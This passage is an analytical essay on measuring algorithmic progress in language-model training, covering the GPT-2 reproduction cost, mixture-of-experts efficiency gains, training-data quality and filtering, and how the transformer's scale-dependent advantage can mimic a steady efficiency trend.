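Even the reduced figure is slightly above Byrnes's limit of 10x, and it doesn't include mixture-of-experts models, so his estimate is probably somewhat low, though not by the factor of hundreds that he attributes to Amodei. The speedrun also supports part of the incremental view, since dozens of small changes multiplied into a large gain. It doesn't show how this gain compares with the one from the transformer, because every contestant started with a transformer.

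### Reproducing GPT-2 for $73

In his nanochat project, Karpathy measures progress by the cost of matching the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Willison (2026) quotes his figures. In 2019, OpenAI trained the model on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that scored higher on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, in about three hours for $73. The cost fell 600x in seven years, or 2.5x a year.

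This looks like strong support for a halving time of about nine months, but it is a fall in price, and cheaper hardware accounts for part of it. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

| Source | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Tuning for the hardware | 2.5x |
| Better training data | 8x |
| Total | 600x |

On these numbers, better learning algorithms improved efficiency by only about 26% a year, a halving time of three years. But Byrnes chose the factors to show that the 600x could be consistent with his view, and says he didn't check them in detail. Gundlach's estimate for hardware is higher, about 11x between 2019 and 2024. That would leave about 55x for the other three sources instead of 100x.

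A more recent comparison mostly controls for hardware and data. Karpathy had already reproduced the largest GPT-2 in 2024 for about $600 to $700, also on H100 chips and with text from the same educational dataset, FineWeb-Edu. The cost then fell by a factor of eight or nine in less than two years. This ratio is approximate because the two reproductions had to match GPT-2 on different tests and chip rental prices fell slightly. Karpathy says many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun.

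## Mixture-of-experts models

None of those measurements includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and have become a dominant design for large language models. Estimates of their efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer range from less than 2x to more than 20x. If the more recent estimates are right, the gain grows with training compute, as do the gains from the transformer and from the corrected split between model size and data. But this gain came from years of refining an old idea.

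### How a router saves computation

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through the whole network. Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of these layers with many separate networks, called experts, and adds a router that chooses a few experts for each token.

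The router computes a score for every expert from the numbers that represent the token, x. It keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights. The layer's output is then:

output = Σ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight. The parameters that a token passes through are its active parameters, and training compute depends on these rather than on the total. Recent studies such as *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) therefore multiply the active computation per token by the number of tokens. Adding experts makes the model larger but increases this product only slightly, through extra work for the router.

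Routers are difficult to train because an expert is either chosen or not. Training can't directly measure how a different choice would have changed the result, so the router learns indirectly, through the weights it assigns to the experts it chose. It may also send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest almost untrained. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to prevent this.

### From 2017 to fine-grained experts

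Mixture of experts dates from 1991. Noam Shazeer and his colleagues applied it to language models in 2017 by placing a layer of experts between LSTM layers. Researchers then moved it to the transformer, and much of their work went into the router, which chooses the experts for each token. Shazeer's team had suspected that a router must choose at least two experts per token to learn properly, but the Switch Transformer of 2021 worked with one. Other designs from that year forced an even distribution of tokens among experts or assigned each token to an expert by a fixed rule.

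In these models, each expert was usually as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced. In early 2024, two groups independently proposed smaller experts. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses one per token. Splitting each expert in half and choosing two of the 128 halves takes the same amount of computation, but the router has 8,128 possible pairs instead of 64 single experts. One of the groups, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, also added shared experts that process every token. DeepSeek's model had 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion were active, and performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion.

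### Does the gain shrink or grow?

Gundlach and colleagues use a gain of 2x for mixture-of-experts models at every scale. They didn't test these models because routing is hard to get right in very small ones, so they relied on five earlier comparisons. Of these, one concerns image models and finds slightly less than 2x, another implies much less than 2x, and a third finds more but doesn't hold compute equal. Gundlach and colleagues call 2x an approximate upper limit, but multiply by the full 2x in their total.

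An earlier and much larger study found that the gain shrinks as models grow. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models, with up to 512 experts in each routed layer. Their fitted formula predicts that a model with 15 million active parameters and 128 experts per layer would match a dense model about 8 times its active size. At 1.3 billion active parameters, the ratio is only about 3.6. With their best routing method, the benefit would disappear at 937 billion active parameters.

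These results depend on the amount of training text, which was 130 billion tokens for every model. That is almost 9,000 tokens per active parameter for the smallest of these examples, but only one token for every seven parameters for a model with 937 billion parameters. Clark and colleagues expected the cutoff to rise with more data.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the amount of training text and reached the opposite conclusion. They ran over 100 experiments and fitted separate scaling laws to dense and mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times the compute, even when the dense model has the best split between size and data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain exceeds 40x.

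The estimated gain grows with training compute, but this growth is much less certain than it looks. The published coefficients, which are rounded, give a gain of about 19x at 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP but only about 28x at 5 × 10²⁵. The largest mixture-of-experts model in the study had 3.7 billion parameters, about 86 million of them active, so no mixture-of-experts run can have used much more than 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 40x figure is therefore an extrapolation over more than five orders of magnitude of compute.

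*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found a gain that grows with compute, but a smaller one. The team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that develops the Ling models, trained over 300 models to find out how the gain depends on design and compute. They tuned learning rates and batch sizes separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. Their formula predicts a gain of just over 7x at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts for each token.

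Most of their experiments used between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so they tested the prediction with two larger training runs. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. The router chooses 12 of 384 experts in each layer, and one shared expert processes every token. They trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and the dense model took about 3.7 × 10²².

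The final losses differed by about 0.01. Tian and colleagues describe Ling-mini-beta as slightly ahead in one passage and slightly behind in another. If it was behind, the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues suggests that a dense model about 15% smaller would have matched it, so the gain would still be about 6x. Ling-mini-beta also averaged 45.5 on a set of standard tests, compared with 44.0 for the dense model, although it did much worse on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This is good evidence for a gain of roughly 7x at this scale, but it comes from one pair of models.

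Tian and colleagues' results also help explain why the gain shrank in the 2022 study. At 10²² FLOP, their best mixture-of-experts model uses 44% less computation per token than their best dense model, but needs 1.8 times as much text. A fixed dataset therefore puts large mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage. The evidence that the gain grows is stronger than the evidence that it shrinks, at least when developers have enough text.

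That growth may not apply to every design. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. In such cases, the gain would be roughly the same at every scale.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between 2x and 7x comes from the number and size of the experts. We can compare designs using Tian and colleagues' formula if we read its logarithms as base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size, since this reading reproduces their 7x. In the table, "medium" experts are 1/4 as wide as a conventional feed-forward layer, and "small" experts are 1/24 as wide.

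| Design | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of experts active, medium experts | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.1x |
| 3.1% active, medium experts | 2.1x | 3.3x | 5.3x |
| 3.1% active, small experts | 2.9x | 4.6x | 7.2x |

A model that uses two of eight experts is in the first row, so 2x is a reasonable estimate for that design, even though Tian and colleagues find 7x for a newer one. In these experiments, making the experts smaller lowered the loss only up to a point, after which it began to rise again. Uneven routing made this happen sooner.

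Model design explains much less of the difference between 7x and 20x. Krajewski and colleagues used a sparser model, with only 1/64 of the expert parameters active, but Tian and colleagues' formula gives that design a gain of only about 5.5x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues also note that Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings across their experiments. If those settings suited the dense models less well, the dense models would have looked less efficient than they are. Nobody has tested how much of the gap this explains, but the possibility makes 20x the less reliable estimate.

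The two studies also fitted different formulas. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier scaling laws for these models, none of which accounts for total size, active size, training data and expert size together.

All these gains would be smaller if the models had to use the same amount of memory, because a mixture-of-experts model has to store every expert, even the inactive ones. Ling-mini-beta has almost three times as many parameters as the dense model it matched. In Krajewski and colleagues' fit, a model with 1 billion active parameters has about 43 billion in total, while a dense model with the same loss needs fewer than 4 billion. According to Tian and colleagues, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that mixture-of-experts models can outperform dense ones even with equal memory or equal total parameters, which is a much harder test than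 equal compute.

A saving in FLOP can also overstate the time saved. In one of Krajewski and colleagues' small models, splitting each expert into eight parts gave the fastest training. Splitting it into sixteen was slower because the extra routing work outweighed the benefit.

### One event or many refinements

In the table above, the gain at 10²² FLOP rises from 2.1x to 7.2x as the design becomes sparser and the experts smaller. On a logarithmic scale, these two refinements account for 63% of the total gain over a dense transformer. The progression isn't strictly chronological, because some early models already had hundreds of experts. But it supports the incremental view, since dating the whole gain to 2017 would overlook most of what later researchers contributed.

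Part of the gain also comes from larger compute budgets. By Tian and colleagues' formula, the 7x design's advantage over a dense transformer grows by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. If budgets grow 4.1x a year, the advantage grows by about 15% a year without any new invention. The transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM depends much more on scale, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase, although Forethought calls the mixture-of-experts dependence strong.

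### What a larger gain does to the total

Replacing the 2x with 7x multiplies Gundlach and colleagues' total by 3.5, from 3,360x to about 11,800x. The log share of mixture-of-experts models rises from 9% to 21%:

log(2)/log(3,360) = 0.09

log(7)/log(11,800) = 0.21

With 20x, the total would be 33,600x and the share 29%.

Including the 7x figure raises the scale-dependent share of the total from 88% to 97%, if we count mixture-of-experts models as scale-dependent. It also lowers the share from the transformer and the corrected split from 88% to 77%. This strengthens the claim that efficiency gains depended on growing budgets, but weakens the claim that nearly all of them came from two events.

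Multiplying the gains also ignores how they interact. If a mixture-of-experts model matches a dense transformer that uses seven times the compute, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM should be measured at that larger budget. On the earlier fitted curves, this makes the advantage about 1.9 times greater, which would raise the total from 11,800x to about 22,000x. The agreement with Ho and colleagues' estimate is a coincidence, given how uncertain the LSTM extrapolation is.

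These larger totals don't describe 2023 very well, because the designs behind the 7x and 20x estimates date from 2024 and 2025. For 2023, 2x is probably closer. A history that continues to 2025 should include the larger gain, but it would also have to include the growth in budgets and any other improvements after 2023.

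## Better training data

The experiments on the transformer, its components and the nanoGPT speedrun all train old and new methods on the same text, so they can't measure any gain from better text. Byrnes's figure of 8x for better data in nanochat was a guess. Other estimates of the gain since 2019 range from about 2x to 12x. Much of the disagreement comes from whether performance is measured by loss or by exam questions.

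### From web pages to training text

Most pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An extraction program strips out the HTML and menus to leave the readable text. Developers then remove duplicates and filter what remains. Training on a token takes the same amount of compute whether it comes from a textbook or from spam, so removing uninformative text can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

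Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a language classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
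| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and several similar filters | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The quality classifier is a small model that scores every page, and developers keep only the highest-scoring pages. Some developers train it on ratings from a large language model. UltraFineWeb, a 2025 dataset, was filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

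Developers can also mix sources. The Pile, an early open dataset, combines 22 of them, including scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings. Another approach is to choose web pages that resemble the questions in standard tests. *Language Models Improve When* (2025) reports that this gives a gain of 1.8x to 2.8x over strong existing datasets, for training runs between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. The method also beat DCLM-Baseline when the target questions came from different tests than those used for scoring, so the gain doesn't come only from matching the data to the scoring tests.

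*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM-Baseline and a standard setting for comparing datasets, with a common pool of 240 trillion tokens, fixed training recipes for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and 53 tests. Li and colleagues found that filtering with a model was the key to a good dataset. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary, Li and colleagues claim a 10x efficiency gain for DCLM-Baseline, but most older web datasets are within 3x of one another in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

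The new dataset combines extraction, several rounds of filtering, deduplication and a classifier. Its developers already had most of these methods, so the apparent jump after slow progress didn't come from a single discovery.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use language models to write training text. They can ask a model to rephrase web pages more clearly, or to produce mathematics problems with solutions, and then keep only the solutions that pass a check. The essay *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites a 7.7x training speedup for BeyondWeb, a dataset of systematically rephrased web pages. It also cites a token-efficiency gain of about 8x from the quality filtering used to create FineWeb-Edu. The two figures have different baselines, so multiplying them wouldn't give their combined effect.

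Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. The student may learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, or just from text the teacher has written. Either way, the teacher has already condensed this material from a much larger amount of text. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, large companies routinely make their smaller models this way, and smaller companies can effectively multiply their compute severalfold by training on the output of other companies' models.

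The student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher or generate its text. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a teacher with 70 billion parameters would need about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to write that text, over 20 times as much. Training the teacher would take still more compute. Distillation is a saving for a developer who can reuse the same text for many students or rent the teacher cheaply. But a distilled student doesn't show that anyone could have reached the same ability from scratch with the student's compute, which matters for estimates of how quickly later models catch up with earlier ones.

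Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) that distillation is evidence that data drives most progress. He points out that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by querying a public model, but they can't copy its training tricks this way, so he reasons that they would find it harder to catch up if the tricks mattered most. The argument is suggestive, but competitors can also learn methods from published papers, and DeepSeek has described many of its own.

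### Crossing old recipes with new data

Beren Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, argues more broadly that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Forecasters often separate out the progress due to compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. Millidge wants to split the rest between algorithms and data, and he expects data to be the larger part in recent years.

Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, from 2025. He describes their architectures and training methods as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and includes much synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. He suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at things nobody tests, such as recalling obscure forum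 posts from 2008.

The comparison can't separate the effects of better text and more text, and Millidge concedes his evidence is "theoretically just vibes". He also thinks algorithms had begun to matter more by 2025, with the Muon optimizer and new forms of attention. He proposed settling the question by training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 and 2025 data, using the same compute for every run.

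*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a larger version of this experiment, run for the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one public dataset and one open training recipe, which covers the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and similar choices. The recipes range from that of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb.

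They trained models from scratch with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the model size and used the loss on unseen text from the same dataset to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Every model had the same tokeniser and a context length of 2,048 tokens. They set learning rates with a formula fitted to trial runs, except for OLMo-2, whose developers had published recommended values for small models.

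They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and converted the scores into compute-equivalent gains. Each score is the average of at least three training runs. The table gives their results for 2019 to 2025, with the halving times that the yearly rates imply.

| Change | Total gain | Average gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x | 39 months |
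| Newer data | 12.0x | 1.51x | 20 months |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x | 18 months |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the separate totals are 12.0x for data and 3.7x for recipes, which gives data 66% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. These totals multiply to 44x, but the rate that Patel and Han measured for both changes together compounds to only about 15x. If each separate gain starts from the 2019 combination of data and recipe, then better data gives a 12x gain with the old recipe but only about 4x with the new one. The better recipe gives 3.7x with the old data and about 1.25x with the new. Averaging each pair of gains on a logarithmic scale gives 7x for data and 2.1x for recipes, so data still has the larger share, at 72%.

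Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once each, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and found that a fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in test scores at that budget. Equal steps in score need not correspond to equal multiples of compute, so the result doesn't rule out the overlap.

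Efficiency generally rose from year to year in both series, but the NeoX recipe, from 2022, did worse than GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the Pile did much worse than OpenWebText. Taken at face value, the Pile's result means that the whole 12x came from datasets newer than the Pile, which appeared at the end of 2020. Those datasets must then have improved by at least 1.6x a year on average. But the NeoX and Pile results aren't good evidence of jumps. Patel and Han had to extrapolate to get both values, NeoX's poor result may be noise, and choosing a different dataset for the Pile's year could have removed the dip.

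The 3.7x for recipes is slightly above the range of 1.3x to 3.5x that earlier experiments found for the best-known changes to the transformer. It doesn't include the move from the LSTM, since GPT-2 was already a transformer. Patel and Han warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty for recipes, because they tuned little besides the learning rate. Some methods, such as extra normalization in OLMo-2, may matter mainly in larger models or with longer texts. Others made very large runs possible, a benefit this kind of experiment doesn't measure.

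So the experiment supports Millidge's claim for small models since 2019, when performance is measured on a set of exam questions. Over the whole period since 2012, the transformer could still account for more of the efficiency gain than better data does.

### More text or better text

Hans Gundlach gets a lower estimate in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* by comparing GPT-2 with Karpathy's reproductions. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and the largest with fewer than 30 billion. If the originals each trained on about 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, the gains are about 10x for the smallest model and 3x to 4x for the largest.

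GPT-2's developers trained the model on a small dataset, probably going through the data about ten times, and they may also have chosen an inefficient split between model size and data. Gundlach thinks they could have trained it much more efficiently by collecting more text of the same quality. He estimates a 2x to 4x gain from better quality with the amount of text held fixed, and says the evidence made him less inclined to think that most progress comes from data.

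At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han's higher figure of 12x should mostly reflect better text, not repetition. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a run of that size needs about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has 9 billion. A run with 10²² FLOP would need about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes through OpenWebText, so the larger datasets would have a further advantage from their size alone.

### Loss and exam questions as yardsticks

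Loss gives punctuation and stock phrases the same weight as facts. For example, 2% of the tokens in a sample of ordinary web text might depend on the kind of knowledge that exams test. Filtering the training data might lower the loss on those tokens by 0.5 but raise it by 0.01 on all the others, because the model has seen less ordinary web text. The overall loss would hardly change, but the model could answer many more exam questions correctly.

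Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues, which found that filtering with a quality classifier improved scores on some tests without lowering the loss, even on text that was supposed to be high quality. Patel and Han found instead that NeoX had a lower loss than GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu but scored worse on OLMES at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Training data does affect loss when it resembles the test text. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, adding Wikipedia and similar material to the training data greatly reduced perplexity on WikiText, and their eight-month halving time may include some progress of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues avoid comparing datasets by loss because perplexity always depends on the text used to measure it.

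Exam questions have the opposite weakness, because developers can choose or write training text that resembles them, which may raise the score much more than general ability. Such tests can also be narrow. The Pile did poorly on OLMES, which consists of questions in English prose, but much of the Pile is code, patents and legal documents, so it might do much better on a test of programming.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should still compare their models by loss on unseen text, because exams become too easy within a few years. On OpenAI's internal code, he reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. He also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

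The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. He credits training done after pre-training. Models can therefore improve much more than the change in their loss suggests. This comparison doesn't measure efficiency, though, because the models also used different amounts of compute.

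Whether progress looks like a few jumps or a steady trend therefore depends partly on how it is measured. Experiments that measure loss and keep the training text fixed exclude gains from better data, and the transformer accounts for most of the improvement they find. On exam questions, about two-thirds of the gain since 2019 comes from a series of better datasets. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer for this reason.

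Gundlach and colleagues leave data out of their total of 3,360x, but they estimate from earlier work that it contributed at most 3x. Including the full 3x would raise the total to about 10,000x and give data a log share of 12%. Using 12x instead would give a total of about 40,000x and a share of 23%, but this multiplies a gain in exam scores by gains in loss, and the product may not describe either one.

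### Whether filtering still helps larger models

Filtering may help less as compute grows, because it leaves less text to train on. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, and a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 20 trillion under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers can repeat the filtered text, but *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that heavy repetition brings diminishing returns however good the dataset is.

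Mohri and colleagues tested what happens when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for many passes over each. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with the results of all five filters listed earlier. They mainly measured average loss on three other datasets: C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic Cosmopedia.

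The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough training it beat all five filtered versions for models of 330 million parameters or more. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of ever doing better on unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process low-quality text in parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest, while a small model lacks the spare capacity to do this.

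Larger models learned even from deliberately damaged text. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order, a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than the same model trained without them, even when there was several times as much shuffled text as normal text. The shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together. False statements could do more harm than shuffled words, but in a brief check of web pages related to exam questions, those supporting the correct answer were at least ten times as common as those contradicting it.

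The advantage of unfiltered text took longer to appear in larger samples. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the unfiltered 670-million-token sample to do better than it did on the RefinedWeb version, about three passes over 2 billion tokens and about ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens and predict that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute they estimate for the largest current pre-training runs, so filtering should remain useful for some time.

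The experiment also makes filtering look worse than it would in most real training runs. DCLM-Baseline's filters leave only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so training on 1 billion tokens repeats each of them about 70 times. The main measure is loss, and filtering may keep its advantage for longer on exam questions than on loss.

Even so, the result is a reason not to apply Patel and Han's 12x to the largest models, and they make the same point. Small models gain from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste, while the largest models need far more text than the strictest filters leave. The gain from selection would then shrink with scale, whereas the transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM grows. Total data progress could still grow with scale if measured against a dataset as small as OpenWebText, which a large model would exhaust almost immediately.

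## How a few events can look like a steady trend

If the gain from a discovery grows with compute, it can keep rising for years after the discovery. Gundlach and colleagues use this to explain how a few events could have produced something close to the eight-month trend. They multiply the gains from the transformer, the corrected split and the smaller changes to get a total of 3,360x by 2023, which excludes gains from better data. The transformer and the corrected split account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale.

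### Adding up the sources

The calculation compares a typical notable model from 2023, trained using 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, to an LSTM that reaches the same loss. The table also includes the figures from the first version of the paper, published in November 2025.

| Source | First version | Latest version | Log share in latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by the 2020 rule | 725x | 352x | 72% |
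| Corrected split between model size and data | 3.7x | 3.7x | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6x | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 6,930x | 3,360x | 100% |

The 2.6x combines 1.33x for four changes to the transformer with 2x for mixture-of-experts models. The first two rows together make up a single gain, the transformer's 1,309x advantage with the best split. If we don't count the corrected split as progress, the list has only one large event, and the transformer accounts for 88% of the total gain on a log scale.

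The revision changed only the transformer's gain. Halving a total of several thousand barely changes its logarithm, so the combined share of the two large changes fell only from 89% to 88%. The conclusion that these two changes dominate is therefore much more stable than the total.

### A trend from one discovery

On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^0.33, where C is the transformer's training compute. If training compute grows 4.1x a year, the advantage grows by 4.1^0.33 ≈ 1.6x a year. An analyst who compares each year's typical model with an LSTM of equal performance will therefore find that the compute needed, relative to the LSTM, halves every 18 months, even if algorithms haven't improved since 2017.

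The next table shows a 2017-style transformer, always trained with the best split, as its training compute grows to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023. Only the amount of compute changes from row to row.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a transformer sized by the 2020 rule | Gain over a transformer with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 86x | 1.0x | 1x |
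| 2019 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 220x | 1.1x | 1x |
| 2021 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 550x | 1.7x | 1x |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1,400x | 3.7x | 1x |

The trend depends on the baseline. Efficiency rises at a constant exponential rate when measured against the LSTM, but it barely improves at first and then accelerates when measured against a transformer sized by the 2020 rule. It doesn't improve at all if that baseline transformer uses the best split.

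Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for modern mixture-of-experts transformers. They find efficiency growth of 63% a year relative to the LSTM and 0% relative to a dense transformer. The second figure is zero because they assume that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2x advantage over dense ones.

But the growing gain explains only part of the trend. The transformer already had an 86x advantage over a plain LSTM in 2017, which is 62% of its 2023 advantage on a logarithmic scale. If every developer had switched to it that year, efficiency would have stayed flat until 2017, jumped by 86x, and then risen by 1.6x a year.

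A straight line fitted to this curve could still look like the published trend. Suppose new models appear at an even pace from the start of 2012 to the end of 2022, every developer switches in the middle of 2017, and we know each model's gain over the LSTM exactly. The fitted halving time would be about ten months. If the advantage had stayed at 86x after the switch, the halving time would be about 14 months. Most of the fitted slope comes from the initial jump, and the rest comes from the growth in compute.

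The real curve was probably smoother than this. Developers adopted the transformer over several years, and recurrent translation systems with attention had already closed much of the gap by 2016. If that was also true of language models, part of the 86x gain came before the transformer. Progress would then look steadier, but more of it would also have come from a series of improvements.

### The rate at a fixed amount of compute

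Holding compute constant removes the growth that comes from larger budgets. Forethought measures progress between 2017 and 2025 both ways in its notes on the first version of the paper. Along the compute frontier, where each year's model uses that year's typical budget, the gain is 21,400x, with a halving time of about seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155x, with a halving time of about 13 months.

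The revised curves give almost the same halving times. Multiplying the transformer's gain by 2.6 to account for the other changes gives a total gain of about 160x at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 8,800x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2025. The frontier gain is much smaller than before, but it still implies a halving time of about seven months.

The seven-month halving time is close to Ho and colleagues' eight months, but it depends on measuring from 2017. The LSTM in the comparison is a generic design that was already available in 2012. Spreading the same gains over the 13 years from 2012 to 2025 gives halving times of about 11 months along the frontier and 21 months at fixed compute.

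Forethought also points out that the transformer accounts for nearly all of the 155x gain. Without it, only the 2.6x gain from the scale-independent changes remains, which over eight years is a halving every 5.8 years. The 13-month figure is therefore an average over one large jump and a slow trend, and is a poor guide to the usual rate of progress at that scale.

In the first version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues write that algorithms improved efficiency by only 20x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give over ten years. The difference between 20x and 155x may come from which model is assumed to use 10¹⁸ FLOP. On the latest curves, the transformer's gain is 62x if the transformer uses that much compute but only 22x if the LSTM does. Their claim that developers with small budgets gained no more from algorithms than from hardware is plausible if the gain was 20x,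 but not if it was 155x.

### Comparing the total with the published trend

The latest total, Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360x, is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000x, but the two cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues' total covers the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, an average gain of 2.1x a year. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, efficiency improves 2.83x a year and reaches 22,000x in 9.6 years. Ho and colleagues use a slightly faster rate and apply their total to the nine years from 2014.

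The annual rates, 2.1x and 2.83x, are easier to compare fairly. Over 11 years, 2.83x a year would compound to about 93,000x, which is 28 times the reconstructed total. On that basis, the reconstruction accounts for about 71% of the trend on a logarithmic scale, compared with 81% using the 22,000x figure.

The 6.5x is still a reasonable estimate of the gap for 2014 to 2023, because the reconstruction includes no progress before 2017. Its gain since 2014 is therefore the same 3,360x as its gain since 2012. For the same reason, the reconstruction can't explain any improvement between 2012 and 2017. Gundlach and colleagues gave their LSTM a modern optimiser and tokeniser, so their comparison leaves out gains from replacing older ones.

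Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers and many small changes could fill the gap. They put the gain from data at no more than 3x, and cite a finding by Ali and colleagues that an inefficient tokeniser can raise training costs by 68%. Multiplying their total by 3 and by 1.68 would bring it to about 17,000x. The same adjustment would have raised the first version's total to about 35,000x, well above the 22,000x it was meant to explain.

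The near match is somewhat suspect because Gundlach and colleagues knew the target before they ran the scaling experiments. In the first version, they could explain only about 60x at 10¹⁵ FLOP, even after including estimates for data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models. They then looked for improvements that grow with scale. Researchers looking for a missing factor can easily stop once they find one of roughly the right size.

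The target and the reconstruction are also so uncertain that agreement within a factor of ten would not be surprising. If selection bias has made the eight-month estimate much too fast, as Whitfill thinks possible, a close match to it would count against the reconstruction.

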